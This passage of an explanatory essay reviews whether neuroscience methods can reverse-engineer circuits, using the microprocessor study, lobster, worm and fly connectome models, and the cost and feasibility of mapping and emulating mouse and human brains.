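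They would buy a large supply of identical working radios, open them, and sort the hundred or so parts by shape and colour. Then they would remove parts one at a time. One laboratory would find that the music stops without a certain long metal rod (presumably the FM aerial), and a rival would find that some radios need a graphite object instead (presumably the AM aerial). The two laboratories would argue until a third discovered the switch between the two aerials.

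After all this work, the biologists could repair a radio with a visibly burnt part. They would almost certainly fail if several adjustable parts were out of tune, because nothing would look wrong. A trained repairman could fix that radio too, and Lazebnik thought the difference was language. Engineers draw circuits in a standard notation that includes the value of each part, so they can calculate what the circuit should do, while biologists draw arrows between proteins. Lazebnik did no experiment, so his essay shows only that such a failure is easy to imagine.

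### The chip as a laboratory animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Other people had already dissolved the chip's packaging in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which are electrically controlled switches. From this map they built a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

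Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours", and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play, so they were studying how the chip starts a game.

Engineers can explain this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or changes numbers that it keeps in small stores called registers. One unit does the arithmetic. Inside it are one-bit adders, which take two binary digits a and b and a digit c carried from the previous column, and produce

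sum = (a + b + c) mod 2, carry = 1 if at least two of a, b and c are 1

Each adder consists of a few logic gates, and each gate of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of this explanation they could recover with the methods neuroscientists use on brains.

They started with the wiring, using a statistical method to sort the transistors around three of the registers into types by their connections, much as biologists sort neurons. Some of the types made sense, such as one containing transistors that store a digit in time with the chip's clock and another that controlled when the registers send and receive data. But physically the chip has only one type of transistor, and the sorting did not reveal what the circuit calculates.

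Next they disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each permanently on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two of them, and 186 for only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, so one of them is off by one.) The transistors necessary for only one game belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which that game needed while starting up and the others did not. A neuroscientist who found such a result in a brain might mistakenly conclude that the parts were specific to one behavior, the equivalent here of a game such as Donkey Kong.

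Neuroscientists also plot tuning curves, which show how a neuron's firing rate depends on something like the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted every transistor's rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Some transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they present as examples has a direct role in setting it. The tuning probably arose because the chip does different things at different stages of a game.

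Averaging the activity in each region of the chip produced rhythms that looked surprisingly like brain recordings, but they were a by-product of the computation. Jonas and Kording also applied Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

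Their last method was dimensionality reduction, which looks for a few underlying signals in the activity of many units. If X is a table of every transistor's activity over time, the method looks for two smaller tables with no negative entries such that

X ≈ W × H

Here H contains six signals that vary over time, and W records how strongly each transistor takes part in each signal. Jonas and Kording compared the six with 25 signals they knew the chip uses. Two matched the two phases of its clock, and one matched the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These were real discoveries, and probably the best any of the methods produced. But knowing only that the chip has a clock and uses memory doesn't explain how it adds two numbers.

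### How fair was the test?

The study annoyed some neuroscientists before it was formally published. Terry Sejnowski told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading" (*What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*). He pointed out that brains have spare circuits that can take over when others fail, that their connections change with learning, and that they evolved for particular tasks, whereas a small team designed the chip.

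The first two differences give no reason to expect the methods to work better on a brain. Spare circuits make it harder to learn what a part does by removing it, and changing connections are harder to map than fixed ones. Jonas and Kording also had several advantages over anyone studying a brain, since their chip behaves the same way every time and they could measure everything in it.

Sejnowski's point about specialised parts is better. The chip runs whatever program is on the game cartridge, so no part of it is specialised for Donkey Kong. In the brain, he said, "the software is the hardware". If part of the cortex is specialised for recognising faces, damage there can reveal that specialisation, as Broca's and H.M.'s cases did for speech and memory. Jonas and Kording accept that a large mammal's brain has far more specialised parts than the chip. But they deny that knowing where a function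 happens is the same as understanding it, and H.M.'s case supports them.

Another reply is that Jonas and Kording analysed the chip without using its designers' concepts. They knew about binary numbers and adders but did not search for them. They acknowledge that a better theory would have been the most obvious help, since somebody who suspected that the chip contained adders could have looked for one. They also say that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating one mathematical operation instead of starting a whole game. Working neuroscientists usually have a hypothesis and try to isolate one ability. Reichardt and Poggio found their equation for the housefly's steering by concentrating on one simple behaviour, without needing to record every cell in the fly.

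The study is therefore a good argument against collecting huge amounts of data and hoping that standard analysis will explain it, but a weaker argument against neuroscience as a whole. For abilities such as planning and language, though, it is fair to withhold the concepts, because nobody has them yet. Zador told Science News that researchers can assign functions to brain areas but "don't actually understand how the brain computes". In an earlier parable with a similar conclusion, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and learns that a computer needs its video card to display anything, but not how the card works.

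Better methods can reveal more about the same system. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) tested lesions on a small network that they had evolved to play Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves. When they removed one neuron at a time, neuron 0 seemed unimportant. But cutting only its connection to itself hurt the network's play more than any other single cut, which shows that damaging a part can do more harm than removing it.

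They then removed many different combinations of parts and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly:

φ(i) = average of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here v is the network's score with only the listed parts working, and S is the set of parts that come before part i in a random order. If either of two parts can do a job alone, removing one changes nothing, so lesioning them one at a time makes neither seem to matter, whereas the Shapley value gives each half the credit. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important in the network.

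The method requires a lot of computation because N parts have 2ᴺ possible combinations. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 random orders, which was enough for their tiny network. Even a perfect ranking of the parts would not explain how they work together, though it can help a researcher choose which parts to study.

### Copying the chip was the easy part

Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported the chip study as evidence that "we are far from duplicating the brain with electronics". That confuses duplication with understanding, two of the four goals. The study is about understanding, and it was possible only because somebody had already duplicated the chip in software. The copy starts the games correctly, even though it contains no description of an adder. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to copy brains in the same way.

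The rules that each part follows are much easier to work out for a chip than for a brain. A transistor has three terminals and always gives the same output for the same input, while neurons are noisy, come in thousands of types and have far more inputs. A wiring diagram alone would therefore not be enough to copy a brain. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, argues that the lack of a complete wiring diagram has held neuroscience back, since nobody could reverse-engineer a microprocessor without one. Jonas and Kording would probably agree, because they call the chip's wiring the "first crucial step" towards simulating it and deny only that it is enough for understanding.

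### One rhythm from many different circuits

Tests on small animal circuits avoid the objection that a chip is not a brain. In crabs and lobsters, a cluster of about 30 neurons controls the muscles of the stomach. Part of it produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in a repeating sequence. Researchers have known for decades how these neurons connect. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* (2025) uses the standard simplified model of the pyloric circuit, with three cells and seven synapses.

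In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder asked how precise the strengths of those synapses and the electrical properties of the cells have to be. They simulated more than 20 million versions of the three-cell circuit and compared each one's rhythm with recordings from real lobsters. More than 400,000 versions produced rhythms within the normal range. Some of these rhythms were almost indistinguishable even though a synapse that was strong in one version was weak or missing in another.

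Marder and her colleagues later found that real animals vary too, with two- to fourfold differences between crabs in the electrical properties of the same neuron. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) reports a similar result in a newer set of models. The model circuits all fire in the same order with similar timing, yet seven of their 15 settings range over more than 94% of the allowed values.

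So nobody can work out a circuit's settings just by watching its normal behaviour, however long they watch. Averaging over many animals can make things worse. Suppose a rhythm depends only on the product of two settings, which must equal 4. One animal has settings of 1 and 4, and another has 4 and 1. Each setting averages 2.5, and the product of the averages is 6.25, so a model built from them would not produce the rhythm even though both animals do.

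Researchers can often distinguish such circuits by disturbing them. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into one cell of a rhythmic network. Researchers can infer the strength of the connections between the cells from how much the timing of the other cells shifts. Neuroscientists therefore need to interfere with a circuit as well as record its normal activity.

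This variety makes it easier to build a working circuit, because hundreds of thousands of designs work, but harder to copy a particular animal's circuit. Two circuits that behave alike under normal conditions may respond differently to a drug or a fever, so anyone making a copy would have to measure that animal's settings.

### The worm's wiring and its signals

In 1986 John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published the wiring of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, traced from electron microscope images. The map was not quite complete, and 25 years later Varshney and colleagues were still working on a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. In *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), they thought that understanding a nervous system probably requires knowing its wiring, but that the wiring may not be enough.

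Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how much the wiring reveals. They engineered worms whose neurons switch on under a focused beam of light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron in the head and recorded which others responded. They got data from 113 worms on 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

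The wiring was some help. Pairs with a direct connection were more likely to show a response than pairs without one. But many directly connected pairs showed none, and some neurons responded strongly to others that had almost no wired route to them. For a more exact comparison, Randi and colleagues built a model from the wiring, with standard assumptions about how neurons behave, and used it to predict the size of every response. They scored it with

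R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences from the mean)

The wiring model scored below 0, on a scale where a perfect model scores 1 and one that always predicts the average response scores 0.

Wiring maps usually leave out how strong a connection is and whether it excites or inhibits. When Randi and colleagues fitted the model's connection strengths and signs to the data, without adding any new connections, agreement improved but remained poor. This is partly because worm neurons also signal without wires, by releasing neuropeptides that drift to other cells. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when the researchers stimulated it. The wiring model predicted that three types of neuron would stay silent. They responded strongly in ordinary worms, but weakly or not at all in mutants that cannot release neuropeptides normally.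 Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, often in less than a second.

Other causes must matter too, because the wiring model fitted the mutants only a little better than the ordinary worms. Some of the mismatch may come from the model's assumptions, and some from the worms. They were immobilised during the recordings, and the added genes slowed their crawling to about a fifth of the normal speed or less even when they were free. Still, predictions based on the measured signals matched the worms' spontaneous activity better than predictions based on the wiring did. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) have since published a map of the worm's neuropeptide signalling, *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, which should make better models possible.

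Wiring and recordings together can already account for some behaviour. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a model of about 15 neurons that control crawling, with input from more than 100 others. The model reproduces the worm's seemingly random switches between moving forward and reversing. But a model can produce the right behaviour with the wrong settings, as the lobster circuits show. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) still describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

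### A simulated fish with a known circuit

The closest recent successor to the chip study, *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026), uses a simulated zebrafish larva that turns to follow moving stripes, as real larvae do. Its circuit has 36 units based on groups of neurons in real fish. The Google researchers had a language model write and revise thousands of lines of code to find a program that could predict the circuit's activity. They trained the programs on three patterns of movement and kept a fourth for testing.

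The best program was nearly perfect on the familiar patterns, with errors almost ten times smaller than those of standard forecasting methods, but its errors rose sharply on the fourth pattern. When the researchers compared its internal workings with the real circuit, they found that it made little use of the connections that carry visual signals forward and contained connections among the later units that the real circuit lacks, so it had predicted the activity well by a method that the fish does not use.

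They then repeated the search, this time giving the language model data on which units connect to which, but not on how strong the connections are or whether they excite or inhibit. The best program from this search performed much better on the new pattern. It also recovered the correct pattern of excitation and inhibition, and its error in describing the connections was less than a thirtieth of the earlier program's. Wiring data were far more useful here than they had been to Jonas and Kording, because the researchers combined them with recordings and a method that could use both.

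Sensory data also mattered. Without data on what the fish was seeing, even the true circuit's equations predicted its activity less accurately than assuming that the recent average would continue, so someone comparing models by their accuracy would have rejected the correct one.

The virtual fish was an easy case because Lueckmann and colleagues could record all 36 units without noise. Their hints also included the circuit's overall organisation and the role of its inputs, which nobody could infer from the wiring diagram alone in an unfamiliar brain. The virtual fish has no signals that travel outside its wiring, so a rule that forbids unwired connections helps there. In the worm, where that rule is false, Randi and colleagues tried something similar by fitting strengths and signs to the known connections, and the results stayed poor.

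### Data, methods or theory

Jonas and Kording wrote their paper to challenge the belief that neuroscientists mainly lack data. They were right about the chip, for which they had all the data anyone could want. But worm researchers did lack data. Their wiring map lacked the strengths and signs of the connections and the signals that travel outside them, and they could not measure these across the whole head until they had the tools to stimulate and identify single neurons. The forty years since 1986 are therefore a poor guide to how fast the work can go now. Data on the worm are no longer scarce, and *CeDNe* (2025), which introduces software for combining the worm's many atlases, says the lack of a common framework is holding researchers back.

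Shortages of data and methods support premise 4 only modestly, because people can plan to measure neuropeptides or build better software, and can roughly estimate the cost. The virtual fish suggests that a better combination of data and methods can sometimes turn a failure into a success quickly, at least in a small circuit.

A shortage of theory is more serious because, as Allen and Greaves stressed, nobody can schedule a new idea. The concept of an adder, which undergraduate textbooks explain, would have saved Jonas and Kording a great deal of searching. Neuroscientists have no such textbook for planning or language. This is the best support for premise 4 in these studies, though it makes the date of reverse-engineering the mind uncertain rather than late. Jonas and Kording wrote only that neuroscientists would not understand a microprocessor "given the approaches they are currently taking".

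## What brain maps, recordings and simulations have achieved

Copying a brain is the most direct way around premise 3, that building a mind requires understanding thought. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) disputed Allen's forecast of slow progress, arguing that people can scan and model systems they do not understand and that brain scanners were improving exponentially. If thought depends on the brain's pattern, not its material, a detailed enough model of that pattern would think, even if nobody could explain how.

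Allen had already objected that a scan must capture what the brain's parts do as well as how they are arranged. Cannon saw no reason for scanners to improve at one and not the other, and cited functional MRI as an example of progress. Functional MRI is a poor example because it tracks blood flow averaged over hundreds of thousands of neurons, but the argument doesn't depend on any particular scanner. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, copying a brain requires knowing its low-level details and the local rules by which its state changes.

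Getting those involves recording activity in a living brain, mapping the wiring of a dead one, and running a model that combines the two. Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed progress on all three in five species. The table below shows their findings along with a late-2025 simulation of the mouse cortex.

| Animal | Neurons | Recorded individually at the same time | Connectome | Most complete model |
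|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About half | Complete, for about ten animals | 136 neurons; crawls towards food |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | 70–80%, about once a second | Whole brain imaged; proofreading unfinished | Single circuits, such as one that holds the fish in place in a current |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Upper third of the brain | Complete, for a female brain and a male brain and nerve cord | 127,400 neurons; predicts feeding and grooming responses |
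| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million (1.4%) | About 0.2% of the brain, mostly not proofread | Whole cortex, with estimated wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | About 100 | Less than 0.0001% of the brain | 86 billion neurons, with estimated wiring |

The models of the mouse and human brains have far more neurons than the others, but they are the least faithful copies, because nobody has a wiring diagram of either brain.

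### Recording a living brain

Researchers usually record many neurons at once with calcium imaging. They engineer neurons to produce a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the cell fires, and film the glow through a microscope. The method works best in zebrafish larvae, which are transparent. A team from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded over 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours while it reacted to moving stripes, flashes and other sights. But they captured only about one image a second, and the fastest neurons in a larva fire about a hundred times a second.

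Other small animals are harder to film. Air-filled tubes throughout a fly's brain scatter the light. A worm has only 302 neurons, but it bends constantly, and its head can swing nearly twice its own width in a second. Maximilian Schons, who led the brain emulation report, says critics often cite the lack of a working worm emulation. He replies in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that even the smallest animals can be hard to collect data from, sometimes harder than animals with many more neurons. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks a worm with 302 neurons should have been easy to emulate, but it also means that success with one species may not transfer to the next.

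In a mouse, scattered light limits this kind of imaging to the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the brain. The record is about a million neurons read twice a second, or 2 million readings a second. Schons assumes that a full recording would need 200 readings a second from every neuron. A mouse would then require 14 billion readings a second, 7,000 times the record, and a human 17.2 trillion, 8.6 million times the record. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a three-page summary of the report, the ability to collect such data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that pace, it would take about 55 years to reach the rate needed for a mouse and about a century to reach the rate for a human.

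Even that may be too hopeful, because the trend doesn't account for the problem of getting light through a whole brain. In humans, researchers also cannot engineer the neurons to glow. At best, they can insert a thin probe during brain surgery and record up to 100 neurons for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain. That may be too strong, but nobody has a plausible way to do it.

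Even a complete recording would not be enough to set up a model. Researchers also have to disturb neurons and see what changes, as with the lobster circuits. A fly has about 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons, too many to test. Pospisil and colleagues proposed using the connectome to test only the pairs joined by a synapse, which are about 0.01% of the total, or about 2 million. This works only if unconnected neurons hardly affect each other, which is not true of some pairs in the worm.

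Allen's objection has therefore held up better than Cannon's reply. Scans of structure have improved much faster than recordings of function, and the gap will probably widen in large brains. Anyone who wants to copy the brain of a mouse or a person will have to infer what most of its neurons do from their structure.

### How researchers make a connectome

A connectome is easier to scale up because a dead brain doesn't move, and researchers can take as long as they like over it. The standard method has four steps:

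1. Preserve the brain chemically and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick.
2. Photograph every slice with an electron microscope, finely enough to see single synapses.
3. Have software line up the pictures and trace each neuron from slice to slice.
4. Have people check the tracing and correct its mistakes.

The fourth step, proofreading, costs the most. Tracing software can mistakenly split one neuron into pieces or merge two into one. A single merge gives one neuron all the connections of another. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and an axon can run a long way through dense tissue, so there are many places where these errors can occur.

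Software began doing most of the tracing only recently. The team that mapped the worm in the 1980s found its computer too weak, so it traced neurons with coloured pens on printed photographs. The project took 15 years. In 2018, tracing one fly neuron took an average of 11.2 hours of human work. For FlyWire, the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, better software cut this to 19 minutes, and the whole map took 33 person-years of proofreading.

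Mouse neurons are much bigger and have more branches. Schons says proofreading one can take 40 hours or more. The largest mouse map covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had proofread just over 1,700 of its axons. A similar piece of human cortex, removed from an epilepsy patient during surgery, contained about 16,000 neurons. The researchers who mapped it had proofread 104 cells when they released the map.

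Schons reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, of the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain. Imaging would take twenty electron microscopes about five years, produce about 500 petabytes of data and cost $200–300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, or at least 95% of the total. The whole project could take 17 years.

The proofreading estimate comes to $100–300 per neuron, or at most $7.50 an hour if every neuron needs 40 hours. Many neurons should be much quicker to check, though, because about 52 million of a mouse's 70 million are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with few branches.

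### A mouse connectome for $100 million?

Schons now thinks someone could map the mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. He used to find brain emulation absurd, and credits three inventions with changing his mind.

In May 2025, Google Research released PATHFINDER, software for tracing neurons. Its neural network learned how real neurons branch and curve from thousands of reconstructions that people had checked. Before the software joins two fragments, the network scores how closely the result would resemble a real neuron, and the software rejects joins that score poorly. Schons says this cuts human proofreading about 80-fold.

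An ordinary light microscope cannot separate things closer together than about 200 nanometres, which is too coarse for tracing the thinnest axons. Expansion microscopy gets around this by enlarging the tissue. Researchers soak it in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, then let it swell. One group expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold in each direction and could then trace all its neurons with a light microscope. Expanded that much, a whole mouse brain would fill about 1.8 litres, more than a human brain. The group took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, imaging a whole mouse brain would take 65 microscopes running day and night for five years, which would be expensive but not unrealistic.

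Protein barcodes help software tell neurons apart. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 different proteins, and each neuron makes a combination of them. Antibodies then reveal which proteins are present. The 18 proteins allow 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations, so many of a mouse's 70 million neurons would have the same barcode as others, but this matters little if those neurons are far apart. In a small piece of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with the barcodes than with a single colour, and software could match pieces of a neuron across gaps of hundreds of micrometres.

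The first of these alone would greatly reduce Wellcome's estimate. Dividing $7–21 billion by 80 leaves $90–260 million for proofreading. With electron microscopy at Wellcome's price, the total is about $290–560 million. Reaching $100 million would also require much cheaper imaging, presumably with expansion microscopy. No group has yet used expansion microscopy, barcodes or PATHFINDER to map a whole mouse brain synapse by synapse. Later in the same essay, Schons puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions", which seems more realistic.

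But even $500 million would be less than a tenth of what Wellcome expected three years earlier, and the estimate fell without anyone needing a theory of thought. This is probably the best evidence against applying the complexity brake to copying the brain. Researchers mapping the brain found plenty of unexpected detail, yet the cost of mapping each neuron kept falling.

### From $100 a neuron to a human brain

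The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent projects in small animals cost about $100. At a constant price per neuron, larger brains would cost:

| Price per neuron | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $10 | $1.4 million | $700 million | $860 billion |
| $1 | $140,000 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | $1,400 | $700,000 | $860 million |

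At today's price for small animals, mapping a human connectome would cost more than the roughly $7 trillion the US federal government spends in a year.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects a price of about $1 by 2030. From 1986 to 2024 the price fell 165-fold, halving about every five years. At that pace it would reach $1 in the late 2050s. To get there by 2030, it has to halve about every 11 months. The projection therefore depends on new methods breaking the trend, as PATHFINDER may be doing now.

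One price per neuron also doesn't fit every species. A mouse has about 22 times as much brain tissue per neuron as a fly, and a human has about 49 times as much. Imaging and storage costs depend on the volume of tissue, and proofreading costs depend on how long and branched the neurons are. Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, ten times the full price of mapping a neuron in small animals. At that rate, proofreading a mouse brain would cost $70 billion. The table's total of $7 billion assumes the small-animal price.

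Schons multiplies his mouse estimate by 1,000 to get about $100 billion for the first human connectome. Elsewhere in the essay, he expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions. An emulation can't cost less than the map it depends on, so he must be assuming that prices will fall further. Imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 of today's electron microscopes, and the images would fill at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes.

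One map also describes only one animal. Between two worms of the same age and sex, 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not be copies of any particular person.

### What the fly's wiring predicts

The fruit fly offers the best test so far of what a wiring diagram can do. In 2024 Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a working model of 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Each model neuron has a voltage v that drifts back towards a resting value v₀ unless input g pushes it away:

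τ · dv/dt = (v₀ − v) + g

Here τ sets how quickly the voltage responds. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Each time neuron j fires, the input to neuron i jumps by

w × nᵢⱼ × sⱼ

and then fades. The number of synapses from j to i, nᵢⱼ, comes from the map. The sign sⱼ is +1 if neuron j excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them, which software had predicted from the electron microscope images. If a neuron receives 30 synapses from an excitatory cell and 10 from an inhibitory one, and both fire once, its input rises by 20w.

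In the simulation, every synapse in the fly's brain has the same strength, which was the only number the researchers had to fit. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

They then switched on different sensory neurons in the model and watched which other neurons responded. For feeding, they used the neurons that detect sugar, water and bitter tastes, and a less familiar group called Ir94e. For grooming, they used neurons that detect movement of the antennae. They checked the model's predictions in real flies by recording neurons, silencing them, or switching them on with light. Of 164 predictions, 91% were right. One of the correct predictions, that Ir94e neurons inhibit feeding, was new to biologists.

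This result is remarkable for a model with one fitted number and identical neurons. It is also surprising because a model built from the worm's wiring predicted responses worse than a simple average did. Different tests may partly explain the contrast. Randi and colleagues scored the size of every response across the worm's head, whereas many of the fly tests checked only whether a neuron would respond or was needed for a behaviour. The fly researchers also concentrated on two reflexes that biologists already knew well, with fairly short routes from sensation to movement.

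The model's neurons don't fire unless somebody stimulates them, while a real fly's brain is always active. The model also treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitation and leaves out gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody had, as of 2025, simulated a whole fly brain with all its neurons active at their normal resting levels. The model shows that wiring can explain some reflexes without much detail about the cells, but not what a fly would do if left alone.

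### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company that aims to emulate brains, showed a simulated fly that walks, grooms itself and feeds. It had connected Shiu's brain model to a simulated body. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web version of the report (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), discloses that Shiu holds shares in the company.

The body came from NeuroMechFly, a separate project that used X-ray scans to build a model fly with 65 body segments and 122 ways for its joints to move. Connecting the brain model to a body is a useful step because a brain's actions change what it senses next, and researchers can't test whether a model handles this feedback without giving it a body.

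The lifelike walking in the video is better evidence about the software that moves the legs than about the copied brain. The FlyWire map stops at the neck, but the circuits that coordinate a fly's legs are mostly in its nerve cord, which has about 33,000 neurons in males. Shiu's model contains none of these neurons, so it can start, stop and steer a movement, but other software has to calculate how each leg takes a step.

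Realistic movement is a weak test of a simulated brain. Vaxenburg and colleagues trained an ordinary artificial neural network, with none of a fly's wiring, to control a body similar to that of Eon's fly. Their simulated fly walks, flies and makes sharp turns along the paths of real flies. A better test of Eon's fly would be to choose a neuron that nobody has yet studied, silence it in the model to predict how the behaviour changes, and check the prediction in real flies, as Shiu's team did for feeding.

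The simulated fly also cannot learn, because the strengths of its synapses never change. A real male fly remembers being rejected by a female and becomes less eager to court. Eon's fly would not change its behavior however many times it was rejected.

The lack of a nerve cord should be easier to fix. In 2025 researchers released a proofread map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, about 166,000 neurons, so a modeller can now follow the wiring within a single animal from its eyes to the nerves that move its legs.

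### Simulating a mouse cortex and a human brain

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a brain, at least with simple model neurons. Schons estimates that simulating a mouse brain would take about 20 graphics processors of the kind AI companies use, and a human brain about 20,000. The processors would spend much of their time waiting for data, since a neuron on one chip may have to signal thousands of neurons on others.

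In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and took roughly 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Each neuron was much more detailed than those in the fly model, with several compartments that let signals interact along its branches.

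The wiring was much less accurate than the fly's. Nobody has mapped the synapses of a mouse's cortex, so the team had to estimate them from data on cell types and on which regions connect. The simulation also left out plasticity (how synapses change with experience) and the effects of neuromodulators. It was meant to test whether a computer could run a model of this size, and it showed that one could. Nobody can properly determine whether the model behaves like a mouse's cortex without a map of the real wiring.

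The largest simulation by number of neurons is from Fudan University in Shanghai. In 2024, Lu and colleagues ran 86 billion model neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. According to Schons, they simulated about five minutes of activity, which would take about ten hours at the slowest speed.

The researchers took the wiring from MRI scans of a team member's brain. The scans divided the brain into cubes 3 millimetres across, each big enough to hold about 2 million neurons, and showed roughly how strongly the cubes connect. The researchers had to guess which neuron connects to which, guided by those estimates. They gave each neuron an average of about 600 synapses, but Schons says the real number is five to ten times higher.

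The researchers adjusted the model until its activity resembled functional MRI recordings of a person looking at pictures and rating them. The correlation between the model's activity and the recordings was 0.98 in the regions where they fed in the input and 0.75 across the cortex. The model's predictions of the person's emotional ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with the real ones.

These numbers are compatible with almost any wiring, so they are weak evidence of a successful copy. Functional MRI gives an average over each cube, and a model could still match that average if the connections among the 2 million neurons inside were shuffled. The first two correlations also come from signals the researchers had used to tune the model. By the definitions in Zanichelli and colleagues' report, the Fudan model is closer to a simulation than to an emulation, although it has as many neurons as a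 person.

### What is still missing

Some of the gaps are mainly shortages of data. Researchers have good sensors for only 12 to 15 of the hundreds of neuromodulators and neuropeptides. Biologists have matched 461 pairs of neuropeptides and receptors in the worm, yet Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included neuropeptides. Building more sensors and adding the results to models will take years, but researchers know roughly how to do it.

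Nobody knows whether a faithful copy of a brain must include glia or only their average effect on neurons. This is a fairly narrow gap in understanding. A modeller could settle much of it by building two models of a small animal's brain, one with glia and one without, and testing which predicts the animal better.

Plasticity is a bigger gap. A connectome shows a brain's wiring at one moment, but not the rules by which synapses change. Neuroscientists know some of these rules for particular synapses, but not the full set for any whole brain. Without them, a perfect copy of a person's wiring couldn't learn even to trace a star in a mirror, as H.M. did.

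The most serious problem, which recording leaves unsolved, is working out what a neuron does from its structure. Electron microscope images show where the synapses are and roughly how big they are, but little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly a synapse acts and how easily a cell fires. Expansion microscopy can reveal some of these molecules, but researchers still have to learn how to predict the cell's behaviour from them.

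That might not take much theory. If researchers record and then map enough neurons in the same animals, they could train a program to predict a cell's behaviour from its structure, even if they couldn't explain the predictions. The zebrafish team has already recorded its larva's neurons and imaged the same brain, and it expected to finish the connectome in 2026. The project has cost over $10 million since 2019. Researchers also recorded about 75,000 neurons in the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex before they mapped it.

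Understanding what a brain circuit does can also help researchers fill in the numbers missing from its wiring diagram. Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of the fly's visual system with about 45,000 neurons. They knew the wiring, but not the strength of the synapses or the electrical properties of the cells. So they trained the model to detect motion in film clips, adjusting those unknown values while keeping the wiring fixed. Afterwards, neurons in the model responded to the same directions of movement as their counterparts in real flies, although the training had not used recordings from flies.

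This worked because biologists already knew that the circuit detects motion, which in Marr's terms is the problem it solves. Nobody could do the same for the human prefrontal cortex, because nobody can state what it computes precisely enough to use as a training target. Anyone copying such regions would have to measure or predict the missing numbers cell by cell.

So someone copying a brain needs to know how cells and synapses work and how experience changes them, but not how a brain plans or understands a sentence. This is less than premise 3 requires, but more than Cannon suggested when he wrote that people need only scan and model their brains.

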